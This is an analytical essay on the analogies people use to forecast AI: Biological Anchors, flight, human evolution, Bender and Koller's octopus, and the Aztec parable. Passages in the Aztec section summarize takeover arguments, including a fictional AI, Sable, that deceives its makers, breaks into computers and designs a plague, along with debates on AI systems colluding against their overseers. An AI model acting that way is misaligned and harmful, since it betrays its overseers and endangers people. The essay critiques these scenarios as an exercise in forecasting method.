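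In 2026 the experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of level 8, 24% of level 9 and 11% of level 10. That adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, 18 years after ChatGPT appeared. Electricity had barely begun to raise productivity 18 years after Edison's station opened. So the typical expert agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the size of AI's effects but expects them sooner.

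The scale lets people state how large an effect they expect without explaining how it would come about. Their forecasts will be hard to score in 2040, because no measurement can show whether AI has reached level 8 or only level 7.

### Birds and airplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that human-level AI need not be far away just because the brain is complex and efficient and nobody understands how it works. Birds are complex and efficient too, and in 1903 nobody fully understood how they soared or steered, but the Wright brothers still managed to fly, using fixed wings and two propellers.

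He explains that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs when a simple, wasteful one would also do the job. Even if human-level AI required only a simple network ten times the size of a brain, our brains would still look the way they do. Their complexity is therefore almost no evidence about whether human-level AI needs a complicated design.

Kokotajlo also guessed that the main obstacle to flight was an engine's power relative to its weight, and that airplanes would have appeared about when engines matched bird muscle. He then collected the data and found that the Wrights' engine was close to that level. The corresponding milestone for AI would be a network as large as the human brain, trained for the equivalent of a human lifetime. The optimist in his essay says that once developers can train such a network, working out the details should take only a few years.

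A powerful engine was not enough for flight. Samuel Langley's engine produced about four times as much power as the Wrights' and weighed only slightly more, yet his machine fell into the Potomac in 1903. Kokotajlo answers that engines determined the decade in which someone would fly, and that insight determined who did it first. That fits the evidence, but a forecast accurate only to within a decade is of limited use to someone who wants to know what AI will do by 2030.

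He calls the case of flight weak evidence and would like to see a study of other attempts to match something in nature. Fusion power, which would reproduce the sun's source of energy, might be a counterexample. Physicists have known since the 1950s roughly what temperatures and pressures they need, but there is still no commercial fusion plant. Flight may also be unusually easy to match, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while humanlike intelligence evolved only once.

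Kokotajlo's essay gives a layperson a useful way to test claims that AI can't do a task because it lacks some feature of the brain. Anyone making such a claim has to show that the task requires the feature and that developers won't soon find a way to supply it. The podcaster Patel argues that models do not learn on the job. He has a good case that this ability is required, because so much work depends on experience. But he says only that he sees no easy way to supply it, and someone in 1895 could have said the same about steering an airplane.

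### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, turned a comparison with the brain into a date. Her report, known as Biological Anchors, measures computing in FLOPs, which are single operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In simplified form, the method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOPs it would take to train a human-level AI. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ per second, then a billion seconds, or about 32 years, comes to 10²⁴. Cotra combined several such estimates, or "anchors". The highest, about 10⁴¹, covers all the computing that nervous systems did over the course of evolution.
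2. Find out how much computing developers use now. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train.
3. Estimate how fast the available computing will grow as companies spend more and chips get cheaper. Better algorithms also let developers do more with each FLOP, so multiply by that improvement to get the growth of "effective" computing.
4. Calculate when the available amount will reach the required amount.

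If the gap is G orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and effective computing grows by g orders a year, the gap closes in G/g years. A gap of seven orders would close in 7/0.4 = 17.5 years at 0.4 orders a year, and in 7/0.7 = 10 years at 0.7. Counting from 2020, it would close in 2037 or 2030. The choice of anchor matters even more, because the two anchors above are 17 orders apart, which is more than 42 years of growth at 0.4 orders a year.

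Cotra's combined estimate put the middle of the range around 2050. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the approach was unsound, because a machine that works differently from a brain need not use a similar amount of computing. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a calculation similar to Cotra's in 1988 and expected computers to match people by about 2010. Yudkowsky also thought that new methods could throw off any such calculation, and that 2050 was probably too late an estimate.

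Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered that he used the report to set rough bounds on the date rather than to pinpoint it. This defense is reasonable, but most people remembered a single date rather than the bounds.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the assumptions in Cotra's report with what happened. AI improved mainly because companies built huge data centers, as she had assumed. She was also nearly right about how fast spending would rise and computing prices would fall. Better methods have so far multiplied the effect of computing power, rather than making the calculation meaningless as Yudkowsky had feared.

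Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the research group Epoch AI estimated the improvement at 200%. The correction adds log₁₀(3.0/1.3) ≈ 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. In the example above, it would raise the growth rate from 0.4 to 0.76 and close the gap in about nine years instead of 17.5. Computing also grew faster than Cotra expected because developers trained their models for longer, which she had not included. With all of Epoch's figures, effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, and the gap would close in under seven years.

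Cotra relied mainly on a study of programs that label images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing these programs needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She then lowered this figure, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on narrow tasks with clear tests than they would on human-level AI. Later research found instead that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on the hardest ones.

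A layperson could have identified this weak point in 2020 without understanding the algorithms. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. A reader could have doubled or tripled the assumed rate of progress to see how far the forecast date moved.

Her date has not been proven wrong yet. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten considers the 2050s no longer plausible, but he bases this on what people now expect. He also works with the AI Futures Project, whose members expect human-level AI much sooner. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected 2050 to be the year in which most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, if they agree on it this century. The standard is strict, since the AI must outdo a 90th-percentile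 professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

The same numbers give a rough date for Kokotajlo's milestone. Training runs used about 10²³ FLOPs in 2020 and grew 3.6-fold a year, so they passed the lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOPs in about 2022. But common estimates of the brain's speed range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second, which puts a lifetime of computation anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOPs. Developers may therefore have passed the milestone before GPT-3 or only recently, so the "few years" may or may not be over.

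### Human evolution and sudden gains

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the difference between humans and chimpanzees as a sign that general ability can rise abruptly. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have gone to the Moon. In their view, fairly small changes to an ape's brain made science and engineering possible, though no ancestor had been selected for either. In 2022 Soares described a possible AI version, the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but the good behavior it learned in training does not.

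The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that this misidentifies the cause. Evolution acts on genes once per generation, while a brain learns all the time. A brain that changed only once a second would change almost 800 million times in a 25-year generation. For most of the past, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass knowledge on through language and teaching, it accumulated, and their abilities grew much faster than their brains evolved.

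AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. Training changes a model's weights directly, and the text the model trains on already contains much of what people have learned. Pope concludes that human origins are no evidence that AI will make a similar leap. He allows that AI might still improve very fast in other ways, for example by doing AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that ancient and modern people differ little biologically, and that modern people are more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. They infer that people who use AI will be able to keep up with it. This does not follow from the history, because earlier tools could not improve themselves or use other tools without a person.

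Pope's reply is persuasive for models that stop learning when their training ends. It would be weaker for systems that kept learning on the job and shared what they learned with each other, since that would resemble the beginning of human culture. The growth of AI so far does not settle the dispute. The computing used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, or about 2,000-fold in six years, far more than the threefold difference in brain size. AI improved quickly but unevenly, proving famous conjectures while still making errors in counting coffee mugs. But Yudkowsky and Soares never said how much growth would trigger the leap, so they can reply that it is still to come.

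The AI Futures Project makes a more modest argument from evolution. Our ancestors on the African savanna were under no pressure to forecast as accurately as possible, so there is no reason to think people are as good at forecasting as it is possible to be. This is a sound reason to doubt that forecasting ability stops at the human level. The argument works less well for persuasion, because people have presumably been under pressure to persuade each other, and to resist persuasion, for as long as they have had language.

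### Numbers, mechanisms and moods

The comparisons differ in how much they give a forecaster to work with.

| Source | Number | Mechanism | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A delay of about 40 years | Companies must reorganize before they gain | Too early to tell |
| Flight | Engines that match bird muscle | With enough power, simple designs work | AI's milestone is uncertain by a factor of 10,000 |
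| Brain | The computing needed, and so a date | Ability grows with effective computing | Mechanism held, but one rate was far too low |
| Evolution | None for AI | Disputed | Impossible to score |

Biological Anchors had the most conspicuous error, but that error was also the easiest to correct, because other people could replace one rate with a measured one and calculate a new date. The claim that AI resembles the origin of our species can't be corrected in this way.

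Some comparisons express a general outlook but give no specific forecast. To explain why they do not look further ahead, Narayanan and Kapoor write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. The AI Futures Project noted that industrialization and electrification came 50 to 100 years apart and guessed that Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar delay in mind for AI, but it acknowledged that the two had never given a figure.

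The AI Futures Project compares people who dismiss speculative AI risks to those who doubted in early March 2020 that COVID-19 would become a catastrophe. It acknowledges that one could instead pick the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, when people feared a disaster that never came.

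## Invented cases used to argue about what AI can do

Unlike the spread of electricity, the story of a woman asking an imaginary octopus for help with a bear has no historical record that readers can check. They can still test the story in part, because the reasoning behind it may imply something about real machines.

### The octopus

The octopus comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. It followed two years of online argument over whether a machine can learn meaning from text alone. *To Dissect an Octopus* notes that Bender and Koller's paper won an award at ACL 2020, a leading conference in the field.

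Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation,

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to achieve by using them. Each member of M pairs an expression with an intent, and intents are usually about something outside language. If someone says "It's cold in here" to get a window closed, the intent concerns a window. A model trained only on text sees a great many members of E but no members of I. Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn which belongs with which.

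In one invented case, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

O goes undetected in small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks of it. O can't try the design because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But B has praised other projects, so O sends praise. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O can't give her any useful advice, and the bear eats her.

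Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Its replies read like fragments of a story and contained no usable advice. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and it failed. They argued that no language model trained on form alone could ever do this task, because it would lack the necessary mechanism.

The claim about arithmetic was already wrong when the paper was presented in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, a larger model that had also learned by predicting text. After seeing some worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 solved all the two-digit addition problems in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. To check whether it had memorized the answers, OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found 17. Today's chatbots can also answer the bear question and discuss how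 to improve a catapult.

Bender and Koller considered the objection that enough text might make up for having nothing else to learn from. They answered that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner does not have to store every pair if it can find a rule that generates them. Someone who has learned the rule for addition from a few thousand examples can add numbers that appear in none of them.

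The octopus also has less to learn from than a language model, because it sees only two people's messages. Models train on encyclopedias, repair manuals and accounts by survivors of bear attacks. These texts describe how ropes, sticks and bears behave in far more detail than two friends would need to tell each other.

One reply Bender and Koller could make is that most current chatbots are not pure language models, since developers also train them on images and on people's ratings of their answers. In their 2020 paper, they allowed that a system might learn meaning from text combined with information about the world. This is a fair defense of their general claim, but not of the one about arithmetic, because GPT-3 had learned only from text.

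The other reply is that success does not show understanding. The people who wrote the text knew what bears are, and a model may use traces of that knowledge without learning what a bear is. That may be true, but the question was what a machine can do, and this reply is about what goes on inside it.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man still doesn't understand Chinese, so a computer that follows the same rules doesn't understand it either. Some critics answer that the whole system of man and rulebook understands Chinese, even though the man does not.

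Searle assumes that the room answers perfectly, so his argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any task that involves answering in Chinese. If the argument is sound, a machine could succeed at every such task without understanding anything.

The octopus argument needs one more premise:

1. A system trained only on form does not learn meaning.
2. A system that has not learned meaning cannot do a certain task, such as advising A about the bear.
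3. So a system trained only on form cannot do that task.

Bender and Koller's argument implied that a model trained only on text could not solve addition problems. GPT-3 solved some, so at least one of the argument's premises must be false. Bender and Koller can still hold that such a model cannot learn meaning if they give up the premise that solving the problems requires understanding. They would then agree with Searle that performance does not require understanding. Someone who thinks GPT-3 did learn what numbers mean would instead reject the premise that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone. A person deciding whether to rely on a model for sums does not have to settle which premise is false.

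The second premise may still hold for other tasks. For example, a system without understanding might do well on ordinary questions and fail on strange ones. But anyone who claims this has to say which tasks the system will fail because it lacks understanding, so that others can test the claim. Saying only that the system "doesn't really understand" does not identify a limit on what it can do.

### The Aztecs and the Spanish ships

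Yudkowsky and Soares use a story to argue the opposite, that a machine may be able to do things nobody can foresee. The chapter "We'd Lose" in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with an Aztec warrior watching the first Spanish ships approach, each bigger than any canoe he has seen. His friends are confident because a ship can hold only so many warriors. When he wonders whether the strangers might be dangerous despite their small numbers, a friend demands to know exactly how they could win. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an unreasonably good guesser might answer that the strangers could point a long stick at someone, who would then fall over dead. The friend dismisses this as fantasy and waits on the shore with his obsidian-bladed sword.

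The warriors' mistake is to treat "I can't think of a way they could beat us" as if it meant "they can't beat us." Yudkowsky and Soares think people make the same mistake about superintelligence, which they define as an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. They also retell the air conditioner story with a refrigerator that a medieval blacksmith could build. They expect a superintelligence to surprise us more in biology and psychology than in physics, because the less people understand a subject, the more room it leaves for methods they would not think possible.

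The warrior's guess is reasonable only if the size of the ship is evidence about weapons. It is some evidence, since a society that builds much better ships probably has better tools in general. A sound analogy needs this sort of connection, which is weaker in AI. The book includes a long story about an AI called Sable, which can prove the Riemann hypothesis and also deceives its makers, breaks into computers and designs a plague. Levent Alpöge and the real model Claude proved that hypothesis in November 2026, when leading models still made mistakes in counting coffee mugs. A person who sees one astonishing ability in an AI can infer less about its other abilities than the warrior could infer about weapons from the ship.

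The scene is invented, but the conquest happened, so this analogy can be checked against an outcome. Guns explain only part of the Spanish victory. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, and in June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his soldiers and allies. Smallpox then spread through the city. When the city fell in August 1521, most of the besiegers were the Aztecs' local enemies. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* finds that the conquistadors' technological advantage "was not huge" and attributes their success partly to cunning in diplomacy and strategy. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* says they did nothing "magical".

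Smallpox supports the book's point about surprise better than the guns do, because no one on the shore could have predicted it. But the Spanish did not plan it, so it is poor evidence that the cleverer side wins by inventing things the other side can't imagine.

A similar case from history ended differently. Norse settlers reached North America around the year 1000 with large ships and iron weapons but, according to the Icelandic sagas, gave up after fights with the people who lived there. A local skeptic who had said the strangers could be beaten would have been right.

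### Objections and answers

Most reviewers who rejected the book's conclusion accepted that a superintelligence might surprise us but doubted that surprises would be enough for it to win.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that intelligence often matters less than experiments, which take time. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn to design living things. According to the review, this seems inconsistent with their claim earlier in the book that no amount of intelligence could predict some results of evolution, such as the peacock's tail. If so, an AI's custom organisms may be unpredictable too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also suspected that there must be "practical bottlenecks that haven't been entirely accounted for". One of his readers objected that every story of this kind eventually makes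 AI "indistinguishable from magic", a complaint similar to Brooks's.

The book's answer is that a superintelligence would get more out of existing data, simulate what it could, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. As evidence, Yudkowsky describes one of his own forecasts, a 2006 scenario in which a superintelligence works out how certain proteins fold. Skeptics called this fantasy, and some cited a proof that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is so hard in general that computers probably can't do it efficiently. He replied that the proof was irrelevant because nature can't solve such problems efficiently either, so real proteins must sometimes settle into other shapes. Between 2018 and 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs learned to predict almost all natural protein shapes, whereas Yudkowsky had claimed only that a superintelligence could do so for proteins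 chosen to be easy.

This case is better evidence than the Aztec scene, because skeptics said a machine could not do something and were wrong. It also shows how hard such disputes are for outsiders to judge. Yudkowsky recalls that bystanders in 2008 could not tell who was right, since both sides had arguments and the skeptics also had an academic paper. But it is one forecast, which he chose to include in his own book, and he admits that readers should wonder whether he was lucky. Predicting the shapes of existing proteins also falls far short of designing new organisms, let alone defeating humanity.

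Understanding AI also points out that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War, but none of them came to run a country. The book argues that an AI can pay or persuade people to act for it. An AI account on X called Truth Terminal asked for money and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the chapter, the account's cryptocurrency was worth about $51 million on paper, though most of that value would have vanished if it had tried to sell. The example shows that some people are willing to give an AI money, but it is weak evidence of how an AI would fare once powerful institutions were trying to stop it.

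A further objection is that people would have AI systems of their own. Understanding AI notes that anyone can match a chess program by running a second copy and playing its moves. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports the reply that nobody would know how to keep those other systems on our side, and that they might cooperate with each other instead. Kraus thinks controlling them may be easier than this reply suggests, and that imperfect control might be enough to prevent them from all colluding. This dispute is about what AI systems would want and whom they would obey, and the analogy of ships on the horizon does not help settle it.

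### The dispute over method

In 2024, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued against such analogies in general. He collected examples of people comparing AI to an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and the sorcerer's apprentice. He argued that listeners learn almost nothing from these comparisons about how real AI systems work, but feel that they have been given a model of AI.

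Barnett also thinks people choose analogies to suit their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report, once relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't picked a golden retriever. People raise both animals, and the comparison gives no reason to expect an AI to resemble one rather than the other. Barnett accepts analogies as a way to explain an idea, or as members of a reference class if the person making the argument looks for all the relevant cases and not only the frightening ones.

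*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) applies this criticism to Yudkowsky and Soares, objecting that nearly every chapter of their book either opens with a parable or is one. In reply to the suggestion that AI might improve slowly enough for people to keep it safe, for instance, Yudkowsky and Soares told a story about enslaved dragons that would roast their masters once they were grown, however long that took. Barnett and colleagues answer that there are no dragons, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's case "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

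Some defenders of analogies reply that an analogy can refute the claim that something could never happen. The chimpanzee, for example, shows that a creature can be friendly for years and then become dangerous. Barnett agrees, but says that the analogy establishes only a possibility, which people then treat as likely.

Another reply is that an analogy makes one point and should be judged only on that point. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and no one objects that you can't tie a knot in a field. This is a good rule, but readers can follow it only if they know what the point is. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, the reviewer, a social scientist, often didn't know. The book under review says that evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it provides energy, and that they now drink diet soda, which provides none. The reviewer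 observed that too much sugar makes people ill in rich countries, so diet soda might improve evolutionary fitness, and complained that analogies "don't tell me where to stop."

Others doubt that anyone can avoid analogies. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter holds that all thought depends on them. Barnett wrote that he expected AIs to be born into our society and shaped to fill human-shaped roles. A critic pointed out that this makes them sound like children, and Barnett answered that he had labeled the passage a picture, not an argument. But the 2025 essay also uses comparisons to argue. It likens suspicion of friendly chatbots to suspecting a coworker of poisoning the cookies he brought to the office, and it uses Microsoft to show that something can be hard to control without being able to conquer the world.

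The octopus and the Aztecs support different parts of each side's case. The Aztec story is a real counterexample to the rule that an opponent can't win if nobody can explain how it would, and one counterexample is enough to refute a rule. But Yudkowsky and Soares also call it "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. The Aztec story cannot justify that much confidence, for the reason Barnett gives. Someone who began with the Norse settlers would reach a different conclusion, and nobody has tallied the outcomes of such encounters.

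*Stuxnet, not Skynet* makes a related distinction between forecasting and exploratory engineering, which means working out whether something could be done under assumptions that may never hold. The story of Sable is best read as exploratory engineering. Its authors say they made up the details, so it can illustrate a possible route to disaster but doesn't show that the route is likely.

Bender and Koller's octopus story fits Barnett's criticism less well, because it only illustrated the kind of detailed argument he asks for, with definitions, premises and a test on a real model. The conclusion about arithmetic was still wrong, so replacing an analogy with an explicit argument does not guarantee a better forecast. It does make the mistake easier to find, because readers can see which premise failed. People who remember only the octopus may go on believing that language models can't do things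 like arithmetic, since the story ends the same way whatever real models do.

A story about a person blind from birth, instead of an octopus listening in on a cable, would have led readers to expect more from a machine that learns from text. Such a person can learn from conversation that red is closer to orange than to blue and that ripe tomatoes are red, and can answer many questions about colors correctly. This comparison is also imperfect, because blind people know the rest of the world through their other senses and the octopus does not.

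### Whether metaphors change beliefs

Shorter comparisons may also influence people. Calling a language model a tool, a colleague or a "stochastic parrot" (a phrase Bender and others introduced in 2021) suggests what it can do before anyone has tested it.

In *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans over 12 months and found 20 common types. They used language models to score how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Over the year, the scores for humanness rose by 34% and those for warmth by 41%. The metaphors and their scores accounted for about 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18% of the variation in how willing they were to adopt it. People who already trust AI may prefer friendlier metaphors, so this does not show that metaphors cause trust.

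In a 2025 experiment, Allison Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, than the other groups did. A second study with 604 people gave the same result. The videos' effect on how much people relied on a model's answers to factual questions was less clear.

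Pranav Khadpe and colleagues found in 2020 that the effect of a metaphor can reverse once people use the system. They gave 260 people the same kind of conversational agent, secretly operated by a human, but described it with different metaphors. Some metaphors suggested competence, like an experienced butler, and others did not, like a toddler. The operators did not know which description each person had seen. People who talked to the agent rated it higher if the description had led them to expect less, although in a separate study people were keener to try an agent with a competent-sounding description.

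A metaphor can also affect which jobs people give an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants were more than twice as likely to hand every math problem to "Morgan" as to the same AI presented as a "black box".
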